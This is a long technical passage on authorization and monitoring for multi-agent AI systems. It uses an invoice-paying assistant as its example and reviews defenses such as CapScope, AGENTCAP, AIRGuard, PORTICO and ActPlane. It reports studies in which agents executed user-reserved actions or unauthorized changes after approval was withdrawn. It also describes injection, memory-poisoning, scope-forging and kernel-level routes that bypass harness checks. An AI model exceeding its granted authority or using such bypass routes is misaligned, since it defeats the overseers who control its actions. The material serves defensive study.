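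Tran-Truong and colleagues gave two open models 45 workflows with planted instructions. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of them and the other in 44, and the monitor blocked it every time. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the share with a leak fell from 84.4 to 20 percent. The researchers also prove that a monitor of this kind can't stop every leak. If the grant allows a sink that outsiders can observe, an agent can put confidential text into a permitted message, because the monitor doesn't inspect the content.

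The checker's report creates a similar gap. If the checker concludes from the PDF that the new account is genuine, the main agent will read that conclusion while it holds `pay`. Some harnesses even present such reports as messages from the user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends never treating output from an earlier agent as proof of authorization. Under the history rule, a free-text report based on a stranger's PDF should remove `pay` from the main agent. The harness can avoid this by accepting only answers in a fixed form, such as "matches" or "does not match". APPA restricts answers from its branches in the same way.

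### How much to take away

The subset rule sets an upper limit on the child's role but doesn't determine *T*. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the delegating model chooses *T* badly. Its 600 office tasks involve no attacker, and in each one the user reserves some actions. In one task, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of vendor payments but to send nothing until the user approves. The agents still have a tool that issues payments.

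Averaged over five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks. The figure was 11.7 percent when supervisors split up the work and passed it to other agents. More than 70 percent of the restrictions lost in these hierarchies were lost at the first handoff, when a supervisor restated the task.

In the first of two remedies tested, each agent passed a policy to the next and could only narrow it. No reserved action ran, but supervisors removed permissions that later steps needed. As a result, the check blocked up to 54.5 percent of the necessary calls that agents attempted, and task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The second remedy kept one policy, compiled from the user's original request, outside all the agents. It blocked at most 3.5 percent of necessary calls and changed completion by at most 4.5 percentage points, but it let some reserved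 actions through. A careful user might have stopped some of these actions, because the main runs automatically approved every call that needed the user's confirmation.

For a routine job like checking an invoice, the company can avoid the problem by writing *T* once, in advance. The harness would still intersect it with the parent's permissions each time.

### CapScope

Coding tasks vary too much for a fixed list, so a model has to help choose the permissions. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, which limits what that model can give away:

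1. Before any agent reads the project, a model gets the user's request and the names of the project's files, without their contents. It proposes the permissions that the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling for the task.
3. The orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the work, gets its own store of permissions. The store is in the harness, where no model can change it.
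4. To start a sub-agent, the orchestrator requests permissions for it. The harness adds any that the sub-agent's role normally requires, then removes everything outside the ceiling.
5. The harness checks each call against the store of the agent that made it.

A permission consists of a type of effect (read, write or execute) and a test on the arguments, such as "the path is inside `src/`". If *C*′ is the set of requested permissions and *D* is the ceiling, the sub-agent receives

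*C*″ = {*c*′ ∈ *C*′ : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}

where *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that *c*′ has the same type of effect as *c* and accepts no arguments that *c* rejects.

The ceiling limits the orchestrator's delegations, not its own store, so an orchestrator that can only read files may start a sub-agent that can write them. This is looser than strict attenuation, but it lets the company keep dangerous tools away from the coordinating agent. The accounts assistant could likewise have a main agent without `pay` that starts a payer when needed, though injected text might cause the main agent to start one.

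Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task to fix failing tests. A "runner" runs the tests and a "patcher" edits the code. An attacker has changed a test file so that its output asks for a new signing key in `src/auth/keys.py`, and the runner obeys. They compare three ways of authorizing the runner's calls:

| Runner's call | One fixed policy for all tasks | One policy for this task | CapScope |
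|---|---|---|---|
| Read the test file | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Run the tests | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Write the attacker's key | Allow | Allow | Block |

The fixed policy blocks only familiar dangers, such as access to password files, so it doesn't protect this ordinary source file. The task policy has to allow writing because the patcher needs it, so the runner, which shares that policy, can write too. CapScope gives write permission only to the patcher.

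The experiment added a fourth condition with no checks. Every condition used the same model and four agents, so differences in the results should come from the authorization. Each condition had 75 runs, with three repetitions for each combination of five repair tasks and five places to hide the instruction.

| Authorization | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
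| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The drop from 33 successful attacks to 3 is the best evidence for separate stores, because both conditions fit the permissions to the task before any agent reads the attacker's text. The model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the CapScope runs. The three successful attacks all came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to permissions broader than the subtask needed, or to injected text that influenced what the orchestrator delegated.

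Of the seven repairs that CapScope did not complete, two failed because the ceiling left out a necessary permission. In two others, the runner found the right fix but it never reached the patcher. The remaining three ran out of time although the tests passed. The extra time includes further attempts after refusals, but the researchers did not measure how much each part of the system added. All the tasks were small Python repairs using one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and larger projects may need permissions that are harder to predict.

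### SEAgent's information-flow graph

CapScope doesn't track what agents tell each other. After the harness blocks the runner, the runner can still report the requested edit to the orchestrator. The orchestrator might then pass it as an ordinary task to the patcher, which has permission to make the edit.

SEAgent, the defense that Ji and colleagues propose, records such messages in a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and each message or tool result adds an edge. A policy describes a path through the graph and the labels that make it dangerous. One of their policies reads, in simplified form:

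untrusted agent → anything → tool with more than low sensitivity: deny

In the smart lock example, SEAgent blocks the call to `UnlockDoor` because the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent, even though the lock agent is trusted and has permission to use the tool. However, SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, which is a poor default for payments.

SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and in an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. There is less evidence that it protects systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues worked through the smart lock case but had no large benchmark of attacks between agents, and they ran their multi-agent performance tests without labels or policies.

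SEAgent clears the graph after each round, which begins with a user's request and ends when the agents make no more calls. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round could make an unrelated request in the next look like an attack. SEAgent also clears the agents' contexts, because otherwise an instruction from a web page, such as "grant location access on the next request", could stay in an agent's context after the record of its source was gone.

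This removes useful information along with the attacker's text. To recover some of the useful information, SEAgent stores past requests and tool results with their sources. At the start of a new round, a model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores them to the context and rebuilds their connections in the graph. Entries the model doesn't select are missing from both the context and the graph.

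Suppose the accounts assistant finds in one round that the account on invoice 1043 doesn't match the register, and in the next the user says, "Pay everything that's due." If the model doesn't select the earlier comparison, neither the agent nor the graph has any sign of the mismatch. A limit on total payments per day would fail in the same way, so the harness should keep facts like these in a permanent record.

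The selection can also reduce accuracy. On API-Bank, a tool-use benchmark, the share of correct calls with this memory fell from 74.4 to 50 percent in two-tool tasks but rose in tasks with three or more tools. In two multi-agent scenarios, SEAgent used fewer tokens than the unprotected system but needed somewhat more messages from the user.

### AGENTCAP's signed tokens

A permission store or a graph works only for a program that can read it. To pass authority to a recipient that can't, the harness can put the authority in a signed token that the recipient can verify. The harness must first turn everything it has recorded about the path into explicit limits, because the recipient can't determine, for example, whether the session has opened external mail.

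*AGENTCAP* uses tokens that expire quickly. Its example token for sending money is valid for 30 seconds and one call. Each token lists the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and the policy engine signs it. A gateway in front of the tools checks the signature and then the facts that can change, such as whether someone has revoked the token or the agent has already used it.

An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent only under these conditions, where the primed values belong to the sub-agent's token:

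*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

When a token is delegated, its action *a* and resource *r* stay the same, but the number of calls *b* and the remaining delegation depth *d* can be reduced, and the expiry time *e* can be made earlier. A token for `pay` therefore can't become a token for `lookup_invoice`. The main agent would give the invoice checker a token for `lookup_invoice` and keep the one for `pay`.

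When the checker presents its token, the gateway follows the chain from the leaf (the checker's token) to the root (the token that the policy engine issued):

1. It verifies the signature of the agent that delegated the token.
2. It compares the token's limits with a copy of the parent's limits, saved at the time of the delegation.
3. It confirms that nobody has revoked the token.
4. It repeats these checks for each earlier delegation.
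5. At the root, it verifies the policy engine's signature.

The gateway refuses the call if any step fails, and it does not rely on earlier checks of the chain. Checking a chain of three delegations takes a median of 0.15 milliseconds.

The condition *b*′ ≤ *b* compares each sub-agent with its parent separately. On its own, it would let a parent that may make one payment start two sub-agents that may each make one. Preventing that requires a shared count. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that carries budgets forward from one agent to the next and checks each request against the session's earlier actions. The system's checks lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings.

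AGENTCAP's main results come from AgentDojo and InjecAgent:

| Model and benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |

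No attack succeeded with GPT-5.4, and completion under attack stayed within 4.18 points of the unprotected agents. On tasks without an attack, completion fell by 2 to 7.2 points. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy did not cover.

These figures are weak evidence about delegation because they reflect all the checks on each call, including one on where the arguments came from. In a separate and much smaller test of the delegation rules, the gateway rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Delegation between agents run by different organizations remains future work.

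### The Agent2Agent experiment

Several proposals address delegation across organizations. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) suggests a standard format that records, for each step, who delegated to whom, when, and with what scope. The receiving service must confirm that each step's recipient is the next step's delegator and that each scope is a subset of the previous one.

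*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested what happens when a service makes the first of those checks without the second. Agent2Agent is a protocol for agents built by different developers. In the paper's simulated claim for medical costs, a client's request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer's agent checks who sent the current request and, separately, whether the authorization that came with it is intact, unexpired and unused.

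The researchers tried 15 attacks, including false senders, changed amounts, extra participants and repeated requests. The system rejected 14 of them at the intended check. In the remaining case, they added the permission `approve_reimbursement` to the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's. The path check accepted it, because it verified only the participants, their order and the final destination:

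VerifyPath(*D*) = 1 ⇏ Scope_(*i*+1) ⊆ Scope_*i*

Here *D* is the recorded delegation path, and the crossed arrow means "does not imply". The researchers ran this check in isolation. In the full system, an outsider who changed the scope would also have to forge the code that protects the authorization record, which requires a secret key.

However, every participant that created or checked the record shared that key. In another experiment, a dishonest hospital agent changed the maximum amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, computed a new code with the shared key and signed the request with its own genuine key. Every check passed, and the insurer's software accepted the claim. The code proved only that someone with the shared key had written the record. If the patient's agent had signed the original limit with a key of its own, the hospital's agent could not have replaced it unnoticed.

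### Authentic chains with too much authority

Even separate keys would not have revealed the added permission if the patient's agent had signed it. A valid signature shows who approved a delegation and that nobody has altered it since. The service still has to compare the scopes to check whether that agent held the permission it passed on.

A chain can also pass the comparison and still grant too much permission. If the company mistakenly puts `pay` in the checker's template, the checker's permissions are still a subset of the main agent's. Every signature is genuine and every step satisfies attenuation, but the agent that reads the attacker's PDF can move money. Like RAC, the monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built can't correct a grant that is too broad. A thief could also present a genuine chain, so *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also requires that a credential work only for the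 program that originally received it.

The scope may also be too coarse for the recipient to enforce. AGENTCAP's token has no separate field for an amount, so a bank that received one for a transfer couldn't tell from it whether the company had authorized 2,350 dollars or 23,500. For invoice 1043, the company should sign limits that allow one transfer of at most 2,350 dollars to the account ending in 0192. The bank can then check the request against those limits without knowing anything about the session that produced it.

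## When the recorded path is wrong

The harness computes roles, budgets and signed limits from its own record of the path. That record can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. In each row below, the log entry for the accounts assistant looks acceptable, but the company would not have allowed what actually happened.

| Fault | In the log | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost origin | The nightly job followed its instructions | Those instructions included text from a supplier's email |
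| Wrong person | A manager requested a payment | A clerk without payment rights requested it |
| Stale authority | A manager approved a payment | The manager had since withdrawn the approval |
| Unrecorded effect | The assistant ran a report script | The script also uploaded the supplier register |
| Wrong declaration | The assistant looked up an invoice | The lookup also marked the invoice as approved |

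Invoice 1043 was a different problem, because there the path was correct and the account number was false.

### Text that loses its origin

The nightly job pays invoices that staff have approved. It has no `read_mail` tool, so its sessions never open external mail and the history rule never removes `pay`.

Suppose the company lets the assistant carry saved notes from one session to the next. Acme, a genuine supplier with a disputed invoice, sends an email claiming that staff have cleared everything it is owed. While summarizing the inbox, the model saves the note "Acme's open invoices are approved for payment." The store keeps only the note's text and date. At midnight, the harness adds the saved notes to the scheduler's standing request and sends the result to the model as a user message. The model proposes to pay the disputed invoice. The session has the scheduled payer role, and the account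 matches the supplier register because it is Acme's.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, survey 683 papers related to agents that save information and reuse it later. They distinguish permission to store something from "activation authority", which is the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action. The assistant was allowed to store the note, but nobody had decided that a note could serve as an approval. The survey recommends following such text from one step to the next and naming the step at which its role changed:

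1. The email enters the inbox session as a tool result.
2. The model rewrites part of it as a note.
3. The store saves the note without its source.
4. The nightly harness places the note in a user message.

The note gains its influence at step 4. The harness can't easily prevent this because the store discarded the necessary information at step 3.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six coding-agent harnesses in *When Context Gets Root* and found that all six could present text from a tool as a user or system message when rebuilding the model's context.

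The log of the nightly session looks normal. It shows the scheduler starting the job and the model looking up an invoice and paying it. An investigator can find the problem by comparing the user message in the model's input with the scheduler's template. This session has no signed-in user, so the two should match exactly, and any extra text must have come from somewhere else. The source is easy to find if the store recorded which session wrote each note. Otherwise the investigator has to search old sessions for an email that the model may have reworded.

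A repair needs a separate record of who may authorize what. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, describe a guard that checks tool calls before they run and keeps the source of information separate from the source of authority. It represents authority as

α = (issuer, subject, scope, ttl, *A*, *G*)

The issuer granted the authority, the subject may use it, the scope lists the targets it covers, and the ttl is its lifetime. *A* is the set of permitted actions, and *G* is the guard's response to an action that the other fields don't cover. If the issuer is a web page, a tool result or another untrusted source, AIRGuard treats the authority as invalid. Here is how a real approval would compare with the note:

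| Field | A manager's approval of invoice 1051 | The saved note |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The signed-in manager | Text from an email |
| Subject | The nightly job | None |
| Scope | Invoice 1051 | "Acme's open invoices" |
| Lifetime | Until 6 a.m. | None |
| Permitted action | Transfer money | None |
| Response to anything else | Refuse | None |

The agent can still use the note to decide which invoices to look up. But the harness would accept approvals only from records like the one in the middle column, so it would block the payment to Acme.

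The company could also have the store record each note's sources and the permissions in force when the model wrote it. The nightly harness would then intersect the session's permissions with those of every note it loads. The Acme note alone would remove `pay` and stop all of that night's payments. Keeping free-text notes out of the nightly job is simpler.

Deleting the note may not finish the repair, because the model may have copied its claim into other notes or summaries. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while recovery has to cover every place where the text could become active again. They found little research that tests whether a repair reaches these copies.

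AIRGuard works fairly well as a whole. On AgentTrap, a benchmark of 91 attacks through files and scripts, it reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3 to 5.5 percent. On another benchmark, with GPT-5.4-mini, placing the policy in the prompt lowered attack success only from 22 to 17 percent, while enforcing the policy in code lowered it to 4 percent. Enforcement also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86 to 75 percent.

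These tests don't measure how much the issuer check contributes by itself. In one published case, AIRGuard stopped a harmful script because the session had no permission to run any script, so it would have stopped a harmless one too.

### The wrong person in a shared session

The harness can also record who sent each message and still attribute a tool call to the wrong person. aiAuthZ avoids this by tying each session to a single speaker, but a company may want to use the assistant in a channel shared by its whole accounts team, where one session would have several speakers.

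Suppose a clerk without payment rights asks the assistant to pay invoice 1062. While the model is looking up the invoice, a manager with payment rights asks for the March totals. In its next turn, the model fetches the totals and calls `pay`. If the harness attributes each call to the latest speaker, it computes the role from the manager's rights and allows the payment.

The log then contains a genuine message from the manager and a payment under the manager's name. An auditor can detect the mismatch by searching the conversation for the call's arguments. The number 1062 first appears in the clerk's message, and the manager never mentions it. This is only a clue, since a manager might legitimately write "yes, pay that one". The search also requires a log that links each call to all the messages in the model's input, rather than to a single name.

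The cautious fix is the rule from Conflux, which allows an action only if everyone whose messages the model has read is permitted to take it. In the role calculation, *U* (the user's permissions) then becomes the permissions that all these people share.

In *Agent libOS*, Zhang (2026) applies similar caution to data. Agent libOS is a runtime that manages agents much as an operating system manages processes. When it combines information from several sources, it also combines the labels that identify the people behind them, and it never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used that source. Zhang uses the labels mainly to decide where data may go, so the company would have to add a step that turns identities into a role.

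With this rule, the manager can't pay anything in a channel where the clerk has spoken. The harness could open a private session for the manager or ask for an approval that names the exact payment. For example, it might show a button labeled "Pay 640 dollars on invoice 1062 to the account ending in 3318" and accept only a signed click. A "yes" typed into the channel is much weaker evidence, because the harness would need the model to work out what it refers to.

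AIRGuard's subject field helps contain such an approval by tying the authority to one execution context, so another agent or session can't use it.

### Permissions that have lapsed

An approval can be out of date even if it is genuine, names the right person and covers the right payment. For example, a manager approves a payment at 9:10 and withdraws the approval at 11:00, but the assistant pays at 16:40 because it read the approval in the morning. Each log entry is true, but the withdrawal may be in a different system's log, so an investigator has to compare the two logs. Version numbers make this easier than timestamps do, since clocks on different machines can differ. The harness should log the version of the approval that it checked at the moment of payment.

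Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 fixed security advisories about approvals in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change. For example, someone approved a script, and the product ran it after its contents had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval never covered. One product ran the newest code from a plugin's branch although the user had approved a specific older version. The advisories show that these mistakes occur in real products, but not how common they are, since thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

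#### Closing a permission with its subtask

Some permissions lapse because the work that needed them is finished. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that removes them at that point. In its main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change into a second file:

1. At the start, the agent can edit the first file and run its tests. The task's written contract lists the second file as available on request.
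2. The agent requests the second file. The monitor checks the contract and issues a handle, which is a reference that works only for this file and this stage of the task.
3. The agent edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and the monitor cancels the handle.
5. If the agent presents the handle again, the monitor refuses.

The event that closes a permission must come from a trusted source, such as a test the monitor started or an approval from a signed-in person. The model's statement that the subtask is complete cannot close or extend a permission. For the accounts assistant, `pay` could open for one invoice and close when the bank confirms the transfer or the user cancels.

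Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs, the agent tried to read a file again after its subtask had closed. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them. In a scripted test of six attempts to write through an old handle, none succeeded under PORTICO and all six succeeded under the other version. The design nearly guarantees these results, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as specified.

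On a set of tasks in real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some contracts closed a permission too early or gave the agent no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't request the permission again.

#### Checking again at the moment of payment

A manager can also withdraw an approval during a subtask. Santos-Grueiro's other system, COMMITGATE, handles this by checking authority when the effect occurs.

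Santos-Grueiro tested whether the model would notice the withdrawal on 18 office-style tasks, with a prompt that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had started preparing the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change.

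| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they were notified of a withdrawal. Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol seldom checked for one themselves, even when they had a tool for it. In some cases no model could have known about the withdrawal, because it came after the model's last chance to check. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's filter blocked some requests.

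An ordinary success score doesn't reveal the problem either. On three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the five models completed every task after the customer had withdrawn permission, and the official scorer gave them full credit.

A second check shortly before the effect leaves a gap, because the approval can change between the check and the payment. COMMITGATE therefore requires the service that makes the change to check authority in the same indivisible operation. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 authorized and 12 unauthorized cases against each of four arrangements, and all four completed every authorized case:

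| Check | Unauthorized changes that went through |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Second look at the record before the change | 9 of 12 |
| Full check inside the service's own operation | 0 of 12 |
| COMMITGATE, followed by that same check | 0 of 12 |

The last two rows are equal, so the security comes from the indivisible check. COMMITGATE provides reusable code for deciding which approval applies and reports when evidence is missing.

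That decision is harder than it looks. Suppose one manager approves an invoice at version 7 of its record. A clerk corrects the amount, which creates version 8. A second manager approves version 8 and then withdraws. The first approval is still active but covers the old amount, and the second covers the new amount but is no longer active. A harness that looks separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8 will find both, although nobody currently approves the payment. If *J* stands for an approval and *k* for a condition, the careless check and the correct one differ only in their order:

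Careless: ∀*k* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *k*

Correct: ∃*J* ∀*k*: *J* satisfies *k*

In the correct version, a single approval has to meet every condition. Facts from different services can count together only if each refers to the same approval. This would also let the company work around RAC's limit of one predecessor per call, since a payment could use both an invoice record and an approval record that belong together.

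The bank can't lock the company's approval system while it makes a transfer. For separate services, COMMITGATE uses a reservation, which authorizes one exact effect, works once and expires soon. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same operation. Withdrawing an approval may have no effect until the reservation expires, so a shorter lifetime is safer, but legitimate requests may then run out of time. In a desktop test with 16 simultaneous workers on separate records, almost no requests finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and about 99 percent finished within one second. If the bank doesn't support reservations, the harness can only check immediately before it sends the transfer and accept a small gap between the check and the transfer.

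### Effects the harness never sees

Suppose the company gives the assistant a tool for running scripts to build monthly spreadsheets. The model calls `run_script` with `report.py`, and the harness checks and records the call. But an attacker has altered the script so that it also uploads the supplier register to an outside server. The upload is not a tool call, so the harness neither checks nor records it.

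*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) provides a way to measure this gap. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to a control in the operating system's kernel. Its software replays 15 fixed actions without a model, while a separate sensor in the kernel records what happens. The software then compares the two records and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network block.

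By their analysis, five of the 15 routes escape every control placed above the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's own tools perform directly
- traffic through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- processes that keep running after the tool call has returned
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining several controls above the kernel doesn't help with these routes, because none of them is positioned to check them. The measured runs covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of this list rests on reasoning about the designs, but the results were consistent with that reasoning. The harness's own permission checks and a gateway, used together, checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions.

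Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, put the control in the kernel. ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, and the labels spread as data moves. For the altered script, it could work like this:

1. The script reads the supplier register, and its process receives the label "register".
2. The script starts another program, which inherits the label.
3. That program tries to connect to an outside server.
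4. A rule forbids connections from processes with this label, so the kernel refuses.

The refusal doesn't depend on which tool call started the script. The company should use ActPlane's `block` effect here, because `kill` ends the process only after the operation has happened.

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 rules from real software projects on 190 recorded pieces of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8 percent of cases, compared with 45 to 49 percent for FIDES, pattern matching on tool calls, and a model that judged tool calls. The other three systems caught almost no violations that happened inside a separate, harmless-looking program. ActPlane slowed the computer's work by 1.9 to 8.4 percent.

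The 75.8 percent also counts whether the agent corrected itself afterwards, so it isn't a blocking rate. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations. Without its explanatory messages, it detected nearly as many, but the share of correct outcomes fell to 53.7 percent. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 pieces of permitted work. In many of the failures, the model that translated a rule from English had made it too narrow or too broad.

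ActPlane also has gaps. It doesn't inspect file contents, and a rule about the program `git` won't match a different program that does the same job. In the guardscope tests, it checked seven of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool calls and one type of network message that it doesn't monitor. Using ActPlane with a harness that checked the tool calls should therefore have covered 14, although the researchers didn't test that pair. "Checked" means only that a control evaluated the action, so a badly written policy could still have allowed it.

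The company can find effects the harness didn't record by comparing the harness's log with a kernel log and looking for connections or file changes that no tool call explains. The kernel log contains process numbers and destinations but no tool names or sessions, so the harness should record the process it starts for each call. An investigator can then trace a later connection back to the call. Jobs handed to a scheduler are harder to trace because they run outside the harness's processes. Running `report.py` without network access is also safer, since a spreadsheet doesn't need it.

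### Tools that do more than they declare

The harness's only information about what a tool does is the tool's manifest, a description someone wrote. Suppose the manifest for `lookup_invoice` lists only one effect, reading a record. The database's supplier then releases an update that marks an invoice as approved whenever a signed-in employee opens it. While summarizing an inbox, the assistant looks up Acme's disputed invoice under the employee's account, which marks it as approved, and the scheduled job pays it that night. The harness records the roles, the people and the order of events correctly, but the manifest still lists the lookup as only a read.

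A better checker doesn't solve this. Even the verified core of *Agenra* depends on what the policy's author declares. In the system's main example, an agent must send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice once. The policy requires the text to carry the label "Public", the address to come from a particular directory, and the number of attempts to be no more than one. A function called `Sanitize` selects the public parts. The core can enforce these rules exactly and still permit the wrong email in several ways:

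- `Sanitize` leaves in a confidential detail. Its output still gets the label "Public", because the label comes from the declaration and not from the text.
- An attacker has taken over the directory. The core accepts the false address because the policy tells it to trust that source.
- The policy doesn't specify where the text must come from. Any public text can then go to Alice.
- The policy requires text from `Sanitize` but doesn't restrict what goes into it. The agent can run the attacker's text through `Sanitize` and send the result.

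The last two mistakes are easy to make because each policy looks complete until someone thinks of another substitution. The other systems also depend on the correctness of their rules. PORTICO enforces a contract even if the contract is mistaken, and Santos-Grueiro notes that an incomplete policy can permit a forbidden effect even when the service checks it in one indivisible operation.

Changing a declaration can also allow actions that the old one blocked. *Agenra* can check whether a revised policy still allows all the work that the old one allowed. In a test on 51 revisions, it certified all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. But one certified revision, which raised the limit on sending the report, also allowed a second email to Alice. A company that raises the limit on `pay` would need to review separately what else the new limit permits.

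A wrong declaration is hard to find in the harness's log because the harness builds the log from that declaration. The evidence is in the invoice database, whose history shows an approval with no approver at the moment of a lookup. The company can look for wrong declarations by regularly comparing each tool's declared effects with changes in the systems it touches.

The harness can catch many of these errors earlier by tying each manifest to an exact version of the tool. When the version changes, the harness disables the tool until someone has run it on a copy of the database and compared the data before and after. This is harder when the tool runs on another company's server, because the tool may change without notice. In that case, the nightly job should rely on a signed approval that the database can't create by itself.

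### Missing metadata: refuse or ask

Several of these repairs add fields to the record, such as the source of a note or the version of an approval. The harness then needs a rule for calls that arrive with a field missing.

Agent libOS checks that its records are complete. Each type of operation has a list of required entries, such as the permission used, any human approval and the outcome, along with the links between them. Zhang cautions that a complete record doesn't mean the action was safe or the database free of tampering. A required source field would expose the saved note about Acme, but not the false manifest for `lookup_invoice`, because every field would be present.

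A complete record doesn't authorize anything in Agent libOS either. The runtime decides whether process *p* may carry out request *r* with a separate test:

OpAdmit(*p*, *r*) = live ∧ capability ∧ ceiling ∧ (policy ∨ human approval) ∧ budget ∧ primitive

The process has to be running, hold the right permission and stay within the task's limits and budget. The call also has to go through a function that the runtime controls. A person's approval can satisfy only the part in parentheses. If the permission is missing, the runtime refuses the call even if the person approves it.

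This suggests that the accounts assistant's harness should ask for a missing fact when a person with the right authority can supply it and check it independently. The harness should refuse when the authority itself is missing, because asking could lead someone to grant a permission that the company had withheld.

| Missing item | Response |
|---|---|
| Approval of an invoice | Ask an authorized person to approve that exact payment |
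| Source of a saved note | Leave the note out and continue |
| `pay` in the session's grant | Refuse |
| Review of a new tool version | Refuse until someone has reviewed it |
| Outcome of an earlier transfer | Ask the bank, and do not send it again |

The last row covers a crash or a lost connection after the harness has sent a transfer. The bank may have paid even though no confirmation arrived. Agent libOS marks such an outcome as unknown, never treats a timeout as proof that nothing happened, and doesn't repeat the action automatically. If the bank gives each transfer a stable reference, the harness can use it to check whether the payment went through.

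The log should also distinguish a missing field from a failed check, as COMMITGATE does. A sudden rise in missing fields probably means that a connection between systems has broken, while a rise in mismatched approvals may mean that someone is trying to misuse approvals.

Nobody is available to answer questions at midnight, so when the nightly job finds an invoice without an approver, it should queue the payment for the morning and continue with the rest. The employee who reviews the queue should see the invoice and which field is missing, but not the model's explanation of why the payment is probably acceptable.

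## Testing a path-based role system

Before the nightly job runs for the first time, someone at the company has to decide whether the assistant may use the real bank connection. That person can test the role system in five steps, using copies of the mailbox and databases and a simulated bank:

1. List every route by which the assistant could cause a consequential effect.
2. Propose the same payment by different paths, and check that the decision depends on the path.
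3. Corrupt the path metadata (the recorded description of the path) one field at a time.
4. Let an attacker adapt to the refusals.
5. Count the legitimate calls that the system refuses.

The tester should count payments at the simulated bank, because the harness's own log may be wrong. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) took this precaution when they tested AID-Guard, a system that ties each approval to at most one effect. A separate recorder counted the effects without reading AID-Guard's authorization records.

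### Listing the routes to a payment

The list should start from the effects the company cares about. Money leaves the account when the assistant calls `pay`, but also when a script contacts the bank directly, or when a tool marks an invoice as approved and the nightly job pays it. The list should also include changes to the supplier register, because they determine where later payments go.

The 15 routes Toyoda and colleagues identified make a useful checklist, since some are easy to forget. For example, a tool's own code may call a second tool, and a sub-agent may run its calls through a separate program. Some coding assistants take file edits straight from the model's reply, so an edit can take effect without any tool call for the harness to check.

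Omitting a route weakens every later step, because AID-Guard's guarantee covers only the routes that the company has declared and its software can't discover a missing one. Someone has to update the list of routes whenever a credential, address or process changes.

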